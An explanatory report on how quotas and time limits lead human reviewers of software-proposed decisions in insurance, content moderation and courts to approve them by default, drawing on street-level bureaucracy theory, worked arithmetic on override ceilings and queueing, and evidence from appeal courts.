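# How productivity quotas and time limits lead human reviewers to approve automated decisions

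## What default approval is and how review work is timed

Many organisations let software propose a decision and have a person check it before it takes effect. Insurers do this with claims, and social media companies do it with posts that a program has flagged. The organisation usually also sets how many cases the person must finish in an hour or a day, because checking costs money and people are waiting for an answer. This quota determines how much time the person has for each check.

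Default approval means confirming a recommendation without a check that could have changed the outcome. The recommendation is the proposed decision, which usually comes from software and sometimes from a junior colleague. For example, a timer starts when an insurance reviewer opens a claim that software has proposed to deny. The reviewer can read the attached medical file and then agree or disagree, or can agree without checking anything that might have changed the answer, which is default approval. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override, and the override rate is the share of reviewed cases that end in one.

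Default approval can be harmless. A reviewer who confirms a correct denial without reading it still reaches the right result, though only because the software was right. No fixed number of seconds separates default approval from real review, because some questions take longer to answer than others. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, gives the example of a photograph of a driver. A reviewer can tell at a glance that the person is driving but needs longer to judge whether they are committing an offence.

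Approval here means accepting the recommendation, even when the recommendation is to refuse. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that doctors at the American health insurer ruled on cases that nurses had marked for denial, so a doctor who agreed with the nurse denied the claim. Similarly, a moderator who agrees with a flag removes the post. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, describes a hiring manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager looks properly at the greens but only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator treats those rejections as fully automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. The same manager can therefore review some applications and default-approve others.

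Some of the best evidence on hurried review comes from work that involves no machine recommendation, such as patent examiners reviewing applications and court lawyers reviewing creditors' requests. In both jobs, the reviewer grants the request unless they find an objection, so the work is similar to confirming a recommendation, though not the same.

### From a quota to seconds

A quota is a required number of decisions per hour, day or month. The time budget is the average time the reviewer has for each case, which is the working time divided by the quota. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), a news release about research on content moderators in India, gives a typical load of about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or about 19 seconds per item.

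That figure assumes that the moderator takes no breaks. An hour of breaks lowers it to 16.8 seconds. The university gives a range of 15 to 20 seconds, and the lower end corresponds to six and a quarter hours of reviewing.

A time budget is an average, so reviewers can spend more time on some items than others. A moderator who clears 1,400 easy items in ten seconds each has almost two and a half minutes for each of the remaining hundred. A sensible person would work this way under such a quota, so an average of 19.2 seconds does not by itself mean that the hard cases got 19.2 seconds. But the moderator has to recognise a hard case within ten seconds, and will approve a wrong recommendation that looks ordinary along with the easy ones.

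Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, calculated review time from staffing instead of a quota. Debt collectors ask the Superior Court of Los Angeles for judgment against people who have not answered a lawsuit, and court attorneys check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. Dividing weekly attorney hours by weekly requests gave four minutes per case, or under four and a half seconds per page for an average file of about 55 pages. Law students whom the researchers had trained to check such files took 14.1 minutes on average. The researchers also audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment entirely and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded. It is unclear how many of these errors came from haste,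 because there was no comparison group of cases that the attorneys had reviewed without time pressure.

Quotas often begin with a backlog, the stock of cases waiting for a decision. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that review AI output, writes the constraint as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of cases in a period, L the reviewer time that a proper check of one case needs, and C the reviewer time available. Suppose that 600 cases arrive each day and a proper check takes four minutes. The work needs 40 hours. Five reviewers with seven working hours each supply 35. Either 75 cases wait until tomorrow, with another 75 joining them the day after, or every case gets three and a half minutes. A manager who may not let the backlog grow, and who cannot hire, will set a quota of 120 cases per reviewer per day.

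Naito offers the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and its weak point is L, the time a proper check takes. Employers know V and C to the hour, but L is a matter of judgment, so a manager can always make the workload look feasible by assuming a smaller value.

Employers actually record handle time, which runs from opening a case or call to closing it and includes whatever follow-up work the organisation counts. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association for people who run moderation teams, warns that platforms give the same names to different measures. If the clock keeps running while a reviewer writes up the reasons for an override, disagreeing with the automated decision lengthens the reviewer's recorded time. Justification cost is the extra time and steps a reviewer needs to record and defend an override, compared with accepting the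 decision.

### How employers time the work

The software that delivers the work also times it. In a call centre, the program that routes a call logs when the worker answers, puts the caller on hold, hangs up and finishes the notes. *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (Christl, 2023) examines the technical documentation of Genesys, a large vendor of such programs. Supervisors can open a dashboard that lists named workers with their average handle times, and can sort the list to rank them. Employers can also switch on a timer that counts down the seconds left for follow-up work after a call.

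Besides handling calls, the same product queues "work items", such as insurance claims or loan applications that need review, and reports each worker's average handling time and number of completed tasks. Such documentation shows what an employer can do, but Christl notes that how employers actually use these functions remains unclear.

Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 call-centre workers in the United Kingdom and Greece for *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*. The workers described daily feedback on their figures, league tables that managers compiled from them, and bonuses that depended on both productivity and accuracy. One remembered an older colleague who was slow because he listened to the customer first and did the processing afterwards. The company eventually "managed" him out.

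Some calls involve no automated recommendation, and the evidence from those concerns only speed. But recommendations and time limits increasingly occur together. Scroll.in published a report on a Philippine call-centre worker whose AI "co-pilot" pulls up caller information and makes suggestions during the call, and who has to keep to an average handling time of five to seven minutes.

In content moderation, the target may apply to each decision or to the whole queue. TSPA describes managers who track the share of cases that exceed a preset time, and it lists quicker reviews, extra staff and fewer incoming reports as ways to shorten the wait. Moderators usually have an accuracy target too, which *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) puts at 95% or more. A moderator who reviews 1,500 items a shift could make 75 errors and still meet a 95% target.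 Quality teams find errors by rechecking past decisions, so how well the accuracy target offsets the pressure to work quickly depends on how many decisions they recheck and how carefully.

Claims review is also timed. Cigna's monthly dashboard, for example, listed a handle time of four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. The company says it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing. Whether such a figure affects decisions depends on who sees it and what happens to doctors who take longer.

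### Three reasons to agree

A reviewer who confirms 98 out of 100 recommendations may have done so because the recommendations were right. The reviewer may also have trusted the software too much, and would have done so even with plenty of time. Or the reviewer may have lacked the time to find errors or write up overrides. Quotas and time limits matter mainly through this lack of time, so the evidence has to distinguish it from the other two explanations.

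Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much, following its advice instead of checking for oneself, even when the advice is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The term covers errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among the experienced ones.

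The override rate cannot separate these explanations, as a made-up pair of offices shows. Each reviews 1,000 claims.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers change | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Detection rate | 100% | 10% |
| Errors that go through | 0 | 180 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer notices and changes, and here it is the only difference between good review and almost none. In Naito's notation, if a share p of V cases contains an error and reviewers detect a share d of those errors, the organisation sees V × p × d errors and misses V × p × (1 − d). The number it sees falls both when the software improves and when reviewers stop looking for errors. A manager who sees overrides decline after a quota is tightened could therefore conclude in good faith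 that the software has improved.

Measuring the detection rate requires independently establishing which recommendations were wrong, and even then it doesn't show how the reviewer reasoned. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the usual laboratory method, in which researchers record the person's own decision, show the advice, and then see whether the decision changes. If the first decision already matches the advice, the researchers can't infer anything about reliance. Most workplaces never record a first decision because the recommendation is on the screen from the start. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes how often people follow advice from how well they can tell when they should. A reviewer short of time may follow advice at a reasonable overall rate but fail to tell which recommendations to follow.

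The cleanest way to test why reviewers agree with the software is to vary their time while keeping the cases and recommendations the same. Extra minutes will change almost nothing if the software is right, and will go unused if reviewers trust it blindly. If reviewers lacked time, they should catch more of its errors.

In practice, the effects of trust and time pressure are hard to separate. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, a paper on medical AI, lists high workload and time constraints among the factors that make automation bias more likely. A reviewer with ten seconds per case relies on the score partly because there is no time to consult anything else. This overlap is only a limited problem for judging a quota. If the reviewer would have caught an error with more time, the quota contributed to the mistake, whether it cut the reading short or made the reviewer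 more inclined to accept the machine's answer. The quota's effect excludes only the trust that would remain if the reviewer had an hour per case.

Other pressures can look like lack of time. In Poland, employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories of support. The EDPS reports that advisers had excessive workloads, but also that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. More time would not have helped advisers under those managers. A target can also change what people are trying to do, as well as how long they have to do it. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to issue debt notices, staff processed many notices without proper review under targets that favoured volume. The EDPS classifies this as a case of misaligned intentions, but the facts it gives fit lack of time equally well.

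Each kind of evidence covers a different part of the problem. Theory predicts when agreeing becomes easier than overriding, and manuals show how many steps an override takes. Laboratory studies and natural experiments, in which the time allowed changes for reasons unrelated to the cases, come closest to isolating the effect of time. Leaked records and interviews show what limits employers set and how workers cope with them, but seldom which recommendations were wrong. Operating statistics cover many more decisions, though in much less detail, and court files sometimes show what a reviewer opened before signing.

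## Theory: how front-line workers cope with too many cases

The idea that overloaded workers stop judging each case on its merits predates the software that now proposes decisions to them. The best-known account is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980). Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, wanted to explain how teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges get through jobs they cannot do properly in the time they have. He called them street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over what each one receives. He argued that their shortcuts add up to the policy the public actually gets, whatever the legislature intended.

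### Discretion, shortage and vague goals

Discretion is a worker's freedom to choose. Lipsky's most extreme example is the prison guard who reports an inmate for "silent insolence", since only the guard can say what counts as a dirty look. Lipsky expected discretion to last, because many situations are too complicated for written instructions and because people want officials to respond to individual circumstances. Adding rules does not remove discretion. American welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could follow only the most basic ones and had to choose among the rest.

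These workers are also short of time. Lipsky cites an observer who watched a criminal court dispose of 72% of its cases in a minute or less. Legal-aid lawyers responsible for 80 to 100 clients might be working actively on only a dozen.

In his view, hiring more people does not end the shortage, because demand grows to use up whatever an agency supplies. When engineers added lanes to the Long Island Expressway, faster trips attracted more drivers until the traffic jams returned. A free public service has no price to limit demand, so waiting and inconvenience limit it instead. This part of the theory fits private insurers less well. An insurer decides which treatments need its approval in advance, so its own rules may contribute as much to a backlog of requests as its customers' demands do.

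Extra staff can also reduce the number of clients assigned to each worker without increasing the time spent on each active case. Suppose a lawyer has 90 clients and actively works for 12 of them. A new colleague takes over 45 of the 90 and also actively works for 12. The office now serves twice as many people, but each active client gets the same attention as before. Lipsky had similar doubts about schools, where hiring 10% more teachers would cut a class of 30 to 27. Teachers would welcome the smaller class, but it might not change how they teach.

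The last condition is that nobody can easily measure whether the work is good. A rise in arrests may mean better policing, more crime or a change in where officers patrol. Managers therefore count what they can, and workers adjust their behaviour to raise the count. Lipsky mentions housing inspectors who raised their productivity by visiting more buildings, spending less time in each and lowering their standards. A quota for reviewers has the same weakness, because a decision counts towards it whether or not the reviewer read the file.

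### The routines that save time

Lipsky grouped workers' routines by what they achieve: rationing services, controlling clients and uncertainty, saving workers' time and energy, and dealing with problems the routines cause. Agencies may approve of a routine, tolerate it or forbid it. He built the theory from observation and other people's fieldwork, which are better evidence that these routines exist than of how much each one grows with caseload.

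Agencies seldom ration services by openly refusing people. They make people wait, travel, collect documents or answer humiliating questions, and some give up. New York City once lowered its acceptance rate for new welfare cases at seven centres by 17% by examining claims more closely and asking for more paperwork. A reviewer at a screen doesn't meet applicants in person and has to ration attention instead, by deciding which files to open and how much of each to read.

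Another routine, called creaming, is to favour the cases most likely to turn out well. The sociologist Peter Blau saw it in an employment agency that had begun to judge its counsellors by how many people they placed in jobs. The counsellors concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected the others. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, quotes Lipsky comparing creaming to battlefield triage.

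Workers often have to guess which cases are easy. *Cream‐skimming at the frontline* (2022) argues that officials judge a client's prospects partly by administrative literacy, roughly how well the person handles official information. Reviewers who cannot choose their cases make a similar guess when they choose where to spend effort. A neatly completed claim may look safe to approve with little checking, though neatness is weak evidence that the recommendation is right.

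Workers also sort people into simple categories. Lipsky describes a study by Carl Hosticka of legal-aid lawyers interviewing clients. The lawyers worked through a general form and then a second one for the type of case the office secretary had thought most likely. They kept returning to the form when clients tried to tell their stories in their own way. In an average interview of 35 minutes, the lawyer interrupted the client 10.4 times and the client interrupted the lawyer 3.8 times. The study found that 94% of what the lawyers said served to control the topic.

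The danger is that the categories then seem to be confirmed, because a lawyer who asks only about the expected kinds of problem will mostly hear about those kinds. Software that supplies a category before the reviewer opens the file could have the same effect, because the reviewer looks for facts relevant to that category and finds them. In *Street-level bureaucrats’ cognitive coping during public service delivery*, Edri-Peer and Cohen (2026) reviewed 129 studies and found that officials' ways of coping mentally include categorisation, emotional detachment and cynical reasoning.

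Whether workers benefit from finishing early depends on how managers assign the work. When the queue is endless, finishing a case early only brings another one, so Lipsky expected people to work slowly and protect some slack. A fixed quota reverses the incentive, because workers who finish early keep the remaining time. On this reasoning, a reviewer who can go home after deciding 120 claims has more reason to hurry than one who takes claims from a shared queue until five o'clock. The difference disappears if the employer ranks reviewers who share a queue by speed.

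### Accepting someone else's judgment

Lipsky's book calls default approval "rubber-stamping", by which he means that workers accept another person's judgment so that they need not form their own. It is one of three ways he lists for workers to save effort by passing a decision to somebody else. The other two are letting junior staff screen people first and referring people elsewhere. The page for the book's 2010 expanded edition also lists rubber-stamping among the practices that heavy caseloads force on workers.

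Accepting the automated decision suits a reviewer with a quota better than most other routines do. A referral leaves the case open, and a request for more documents brings it back next week, but acceptance closes it at once. It also leaves a record that looks the same as one from a careful review. Lipsky noted that managers have to rely mainly on front-line workers' own notes to check their work, and that workers write those notes sketchily and defensively. The records let managers confirm that someone followed a procedure, but seldom let them tell whether the decision suited the case.

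Accepting the automated decision also protects the worker's conscience. Lipsky observed that workers often deny having any choice, with phrases such as "It's the law", and that this shields them from clients' demands and from their own sense of falling short. A reviewer could use "The system decided" in the same way. Workers sometimes say such things to end an argument, but sometimes they believe them, and Lipsky adds that they come to regard their adaptations as requirements of the job. Interviews can therefore mislead, because a reviewer who sincerely reports having had no choice may have had one and stopped noticing it.

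Heavy caseloads do not always produce agreement, however. Staff at a community centre in Roxbury, a district of Boston, stretched out their interviews to avoid taking the next client. They were overloaded too, but stalling was easier for them than speeding up. The theory therefore predicts that workers will choose whichever routine is easiest for them. A daily quota makes stalling harder, and if accepting the software's proposal is also quicker than departing from it, default approval becomes the easiest routine left.

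### How targets change the cheapest routine

Evelyn Brodkin, a scholar of welfare agencies at the University of Chicago, applied this reasoning to performance targets in *Policy Work* (2011), a study of welfare reform in a large city agency. Staff used their discretion to adjust to the incentives the targets created, and developed informal practices that were more varied than managers recognised and that the performance figures did not capture. These findings challenged the assumption, which many governments had come to hold, that they could reward agencies for results and leave the methods to the staff.

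Her argument implies that a target changes how much each routine helps or hurts the reviewer. If an insurer counts only finished decisions, a reviewer gains nothing by opening a medical file. If it also counts denials that are later reversed on appeal, careless agreement becomes risky for the reviewer, but mainly when the patient is likely to appeal. The reviewer then has a reason to read those patients' files and to keep approving the automated decision by default for everyone else. Reversals would fall, but little would change for most patients.

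Brodkin (2015), in *Street-Level Organizations and the "Real World" of Workfare*, makes the general point that administrative data and outcome measures capture little of what front-line workers do. This is a good reason not to accept an insurer's or a platform's figures as proof of careful review, though it isn't evidence that the review was careless.

### Coping that helps the client

*Coping During Public Service Delivery* (Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues, 2015) reviewed more than 30 years of research and found that some workers ration their services under stress, and others bend or break rules to help a client. It called the helpful responses "moving towards clients" and concluded that front-line workers often choose them even in stressful conditions, although Lipsky's book can leave the impression that pressure always makes workers worse. Workload, profession and the amount of discretion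 workers had all mattered to how they coped.

*Revisiting coping mechanisms on the street-level*, a later review of 165 studies, adds a family of responses called "moving with clients", in which officials deliberately involve clients in working out the service they get.

Most of this research concerns workers who meet the people they decide about, and that contact may lead them to favour the client. Lipsky discusses officials who settle a case before the family arrives, or who announce bad news later, and he worries that they weigh clients' interests less when the clients are absent. Insurance doctors who see only a file and moderators who see only a post always decide without the client present. The generous responses that Tummers and colleagues found may therefore be rarer in screen-based review, though their literature review cannot establish this.

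### Whether software removes discretion

All of this assumes that front-line workers still have discretion. Lipsky thought they would, because human services call for judgment that nobody can program. But twenty years later, the Dutch scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that information technology was transforming large public agencies that handle individual cases. In some of these agencies, the street-level official had vanished. System analysts and software designers now made the important choices, deciding in advance which facts the program would use and what would follow from them.

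If Bovens and Zouridis are right, a study of hurried reviewers can miss the most important person, the system's designer. A designer who sets the threshold at which software flags a claim for denial affects every claimant, and may never work under a quota. But they described agencies where officials no longer decided individual cases. In organisations that keep a human reviewer, the designer determines how the software makes recommendations, but the reviewer can still reject them if there is time.

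Others replied that discretion survives in altered form. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion*, Evans and Harris argued that more rules do not necessarily mean more control and may even create discretion, since somebody has to interpret them. Rossi, Tuurnas and Stenvall (2024), in *Street-level bureaucrats as policymakers in the implementation of information system*, likewise treat front-line social services staff as policymakers during the introduction of a new system.

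An older case in Lipsky's book shows how workers can get round a rule they cannot change. American hospitals for military veterans could not treat outpatients, except people who needed tests before an expected admission. Doctors used this exemption for many patients who were never admitted. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient care openly, one of them took 148 patients into the new programme in five months. Over the same period, the number of patients in its exempt category fell from 122 to 73, and 51 patients moved directly from that category to the new programme.

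The doctors entered different information because they could not change the rule. A caseworker who disagrees with a score could likewise change an answer on the form to get a different score. The log would then show agreement with the software, although the caseworker had in effect overridden it. Such workarounds also take time, so they should become rarer under a tight quota, as should open overrides.

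### Officials who receive algorithmic advice

Experiments on public officials have mostly examined trust and prejudice. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants chose which teacher's contract a school should not renew, and saw a prediction of the teachers' performance from either an algorithm or human experts. They followed the algorithm no more than they followed the experts. This counts against a special deference to machines, but it fits Lipsky's rubber-stamping, in which workers accept a judgment because someone else has already made it.

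In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, again regardless of its source. The two researchers call this selective adherence. The pattern did not appear in the third experiment, whose participants were civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so the participants may have been unusually alert to the problem.

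Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just Like I Thought*, gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They varied whether the advice matched the officer's intuition and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed advice that confirmed what they already thought, and the explanations made no difference. This suggests that the officers did not trust the software blindly, but their review may still be a weak check, because a reviewer who accepts only advice they already agree with will miss the errors they share with the software.

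Neither study varied caseload or the time allowed. The participants had no queue of cases waiting, and disagreeing had no negative consequences for them. The finding might not carry over to review under a quota, because an officer who has several seconds for a case, rather than several minutes, may not form an opinion to compare with the machine's.

Austria's public employment service developed a system that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups. Counsellors formally had the final say. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) examines the system largely through documents about its design. These can show what counsellors were allowed to do, but not how often busy counsellors would have done it. Poland's profiling of jobseekers did produce figures on overrides, but those figures have problems too.

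### What the theory predicts that overtrust does not

Reviewers who simply trust the software see nothing to override, so a shorter queue, more time per case or an easier override form should make little difference to them. Reviewers who are coping with too many cases have doubts, or would have them after a minute's reading, but lack the time to act on them. If coping is the better explanation, agreement with the software should rise with caseload and fall when disagreeing takes less time and effort, even if the software stays the same.

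The caseload prediction is hard to test, partly because a heavy workload can itself increase automation bias and partly because Lipsky qualified the prediction. He thought that a modest cut in caseload might be too small to improve practice, and that habits formed under pressure might persist after the pressure eased. A trial that reduced caseloads by a tenth and found no change would therefore not refute him. Some allowance of this kind is reasonable, but it makes the theory difficult to disprove without a large and lasting cut.

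Changing how much work it takes to justify an override gives a sharper test. An employer could let half its reviewers override with a single click while the others still write a paragraph, and give both groups the same cases and quota. More overrides in the one-click group would mean that some reviewers had been suppressing disagreement. The employer would have to introduce the change without seeming to ask for more overrides, and check whether the additional ones were correct, because one-click overrides also make careless disagreement easier.

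Lipsky also found that workers who cannot serve everyone well often preserve their self-respect by serving a few people very well. A public defender, for example, may take a handful of cases to trial and settle the rest. His theory therefore predicts that overloaded reviewers will read some files closely and accept long runs of others almost unread. Their choice of which files to read closely may depend as much on their sympathies as on how likely the software is to be wrong.

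## Theory: how a time budget limits the number of rejections

Because rejecting a recommendation usually takes longer than accepting it, the time budget limits how many a reviewer can reject, however many are wrong.

### The ceiling on overrides

Let B be the time budget per case, t the time spent reading each case and w the justification cost, all in minutes. If the reviewer overrides a share r of cases, the average time per case is t + rw, which has to fit the budget:

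t + rw ≤ B

Rearranging gives the highest possible override rate:

r ≤ (B − t) / w

The numbers in the following examples are assumed. Suppose a reviewer has a budget of four minutes per case, the same as the handle time on Cigna's dashboard, and needs three minutes to read each case and five more minutes for each override. Reading 100 cases takes 300 of the 400 available minutes. The remaining 100 minutes are enough for 20 overrides, so the override rate cannot exceed 20%.

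If 30% of the recommendations are wrong, overriding them all would take 150 minutes, but the reviewer has only 100. The reviewer must either approve ten wrong recommendations or cut reading time to 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 minutes per case, and would then probably notice fewer errors. Naito gives the example of patent examiners, who search less when they have fewer hours per application.

The limit on rejections matters only if there are enough errors to reach it. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, reading and overriding take an average of 3.5 minutes per case, which leaves the reviewer half a minute per case to spare.

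### Checking only some cases

Reviewers under such a limit can accept some cases with a click and check the others properly. Assume that a click takes 0.25 minutes, a proper check takes 6 and an override takes 5 more. Assume also that 30% of recommendations are wrong, a proper check catches 80% of those errors, and the reviewer chooses which cases to check at random.

A checked case ends in an override 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of the time, so it takes 6 + 0.24 × 5 = 7.2 minutes on average. If the reviewer checks a share s of cases, the four-minute budget gives

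0.25 × (1 − s) + 7.2 × s = 4

and so s = 3.75 / 6.95, or about 54%. The override rate is 0.54 × 0.24, about 13%, and the detection rate is 0.54 × 0.8, about 43%. Out of 1,000 cases, the reviewer default-approves about 460. Of the 300 wrong recommendations, about 130 end in an override and 170 go through.

Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Change | Cases checked | Override rate | Detection rate |
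|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 13% | 43% |
| Budget of 2 minutes | 25% | 6% | 20% |
| Overrides take no extra time | 65% | 16% | 52% |
| 50% of recommendations wrong | 48% | 19% | 39% |
| 5% of recommendations wrong | 63% | 3% | 50% |

Halving the time budget more than halves the detection rate, because the reviewer still has to spend time clicking through every case. Eliminating the time spent justifying rejections helps as much as adding 47 seconds to every case. The detection rate is lower for software that makes more errors, because each error the reviewer finds takes five minutes away from looking for others.

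Whether a reviewer would catch more errors by skimming every case than by checking only some properly depends on how quickly errors come to light. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, borrows a rule from search theory: the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. Under this rule, the first minutes of a check are the most productive. If a six-minute check catches 80% of errors, the rule implies that a reviewer with the same time budget would catch 57% by spending about 3.1 minutes on every case, compared with 43% by checking half the cases properly.

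But if the reviewer spends the first three minutes of every check opening the file and finding the right page, skimming everything catches only about 27%. A long medical file probably resembles this case more than a short social media post does.

### When the employer measures speed but not accuracy

The arithmetic gives the most a reviewer can do in the time, but the reviewer may choose to do less. Economists study such choices with principal–agent models, in which an employer (the principal) sets the pay of a worker (the agent) whose effort the employer cannot fully observe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers workers whose tasks compete for the same attention. These workers divide their attention so that a little more of it would earn the same reward on any task. If the employer rewards speed and cannot measure accuracy, a worker who moves a minute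 from accuracy to speed always gains some reward and loses none, so attention moves to speed.

They illustrated this with a building contractor working on someone's home. The customer can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. Assuming that a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing, they proved that the best contract pays a fixed sum and no bonus for finishing on time. The proof also assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the customer asks. They also observed that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully.

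Unlike a reviewer paid a piece rate, one who has met a quota gains nothing from making another decision. The theory therefore applies most strongly where the quota takes up the whole shift, or where managers rank reviewers by speed.

Even a reviewer whose employer does reward accuracy may reasonably accept worse advice than their own judgment. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derived the condition for a rational person to accept an AI system's answer without working on the problem:

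P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ / (γ + β)

Here P(AI) and P(human) are the chances that the software and the reviewer would be right, λ is the effort of working out the answer, γ is the reward for being right and β is the penalty for being wrong. Suppose a reviewer would be right 90% of the time, and values the effort at six minutes of their time and the reward and penalty together at an hour. Then λ / (γ + β) is 0.1, and the reviewer accepts the software's answer if the software is right at least 80% of the time, even without overestimating its accuracy.

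The researchers tested a remedy on 180 people who classified distorted photographs with AI advice. They offered a bonus for solving a photograph independently. Offering it only when the AI was unsure reduced overreliance and improved results. When a fixed bonus applied to every photograph, some people sacrificed accuracy to earn it. Everyone had the same five-minute limit, so the experiment supports the argument about incentives but does not test the effect of time.

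Lijo's model adds the worker's belief about how often the software errs. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to deal with if it is missed. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the software is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. But often someone other than the reviewer spends those ten hours. If a missed error takes only one hour of the reviewer's own time, the threshold rises to 10% by the same formula.

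In this model, a worker who thinks the software errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. Overtrust therefore makes work faster and worse, as a tight quota does, so one cannot tell from handle times which of the two is the cause.

### How a backlog shortens the time budget

Managers set the time budget partly by how long cases wait. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, applied a standard result from queueing theory to human review of AI output. The average wait before a review begins equals the average review time multiplied by a factor for how much review times vary and by ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of working time that reviewers are busy.

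Suppose one reviewer receives a case every five minutes on average, at irregular intervals, and spends four minutes on each. The reviewer is busy 80% of the time, so ρ / (1 − ρ) is 4. The variability factor is close to 1 if the reviewer checks about half the cases, as in the earlier example, so the average wait is about 16 minutes. If the arrival rate rises by an eighth, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, ρ / (1 − ρ) rises to 9, and the average wait grows to about 36 minutes. To restore the 16-minute wait without hiring, a manager has to cut the average review to about 3.6 minutes, which lowers the detection rate from 43% to about 39%.

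*Quality–Speed Conundrum* models services that improve when they take longer. Customers decide whether to join the queue based on quality, delay and price, so the queue can shrink because some customers stay away. A patient who needs an insurer's approval cannot easily go elsewhere, so hurried review won't shorten the queue by driving patients away.

Reviewers may also respond to the queue without an order from a manager. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each AI draft, estimates its risk of error and checks it only if the risk exceeds

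θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost of delaying everyone else in the queue, K the loss from a missed error and κ the reviewer's skill at checking (a higher κ here means faster detection, unlike in Lijo's formula). A longer queue raises θ, and so raises the threshold. In one numerical example, risky drafts became more common and checking them lengthened the queue. The threshold rose from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewer would have passed a draft with a 30% chance of error unchecked. This happens with no bias on the reviewer's part, though it does assume that the reviewer cares about delay, or has a manager who does.

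Missed errors can add to the queue by returning as complaints and appeals. In the four-minute example, about 17% of all cases go through with an error. If a fifth of those come back and each takes 20 minutes to correct, they add about 0.7 minutes of work per original case. An office's handle times therefore overstate the time it saves by hurrying, unless another department handles the returned cases.

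There is fairly good evidence that people speed up under load. *What's in a Queue? (2026)* reports in its survey of earlier research that workers usually go faster when the system is busier, although very high loads may tire them and slow them down again. When busy, they also pass more requests to other people if they can. Most of this research measured speed but not quality.

American appeal courts provide some evidence that reviewers reject fewer decisions when their caseloads rise. An appeal judge reviews a trial court's ruling and either affirms or reverses it. Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, studied a surge of immigration appeals that began in 2002 and raised the caseloads of two federal appeal courts by more than 40%. Huang looked only at civil cases, which had nothing to do with immigration. Both courts began to reverse fewer of them, while reversal rates in the other regional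 courts stayed roughly level. In one of the two, the Second Circuit, reversals had also fallen during a shortage of judges a few years earlier and recovered when new judges arrived, which makes a gradual change in the law or in the judges' politics an unlikely explanation.

The court data don't show whether the missing reversals would have been correct, or how the workload changed the decisions. In *Response to an Unwarranted Accusation* (2017), Jon Newman, a senior judge of the Second Circuit, disputed a later article that made a similar argument and put the fall in his court at 1.3 percentage points. He accepted that figure but thought a slight change in the mix of cases was a more likely explanation. He added that although filings rose by 66%, the number of cases each judge considered per sitting rose by only 17%. A change in the mix of cases doesn't explain the recovery after the earlier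 shortage as easily, so Huang's evidence still favours a workload effect, probably a modest one.

### Why audits and reversals pull the other way

Reviewers who expect audits have a reason to spend time on accuracy. In the earlier example, the reviewer can either click to approve a recommendation or check the case first. Checking takes 6.95 minutes longer, including the time for any override, and prevents an error in 24% of cases. If auditors recheck one decision in twenty, checking spares the reviewer a penalty in 1.2% of cases. Checking is then worthwhile only if the penalty feels at least as bad as losing 579 minutes, or nearly ten hours. If only 3% of recommendations are wrong, the penalty has to feel as bad as losing more than 80 hours.

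Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. When pay depends linearly on the accuracy of the final answers, the payment needed to keep people checking grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate formulas also require payments that grow without limit as p approaches zero, and random spot checks do not solve the problem. This is because a reviewer who accepts everything from very accurate software will look almost as accurate as a careful one.

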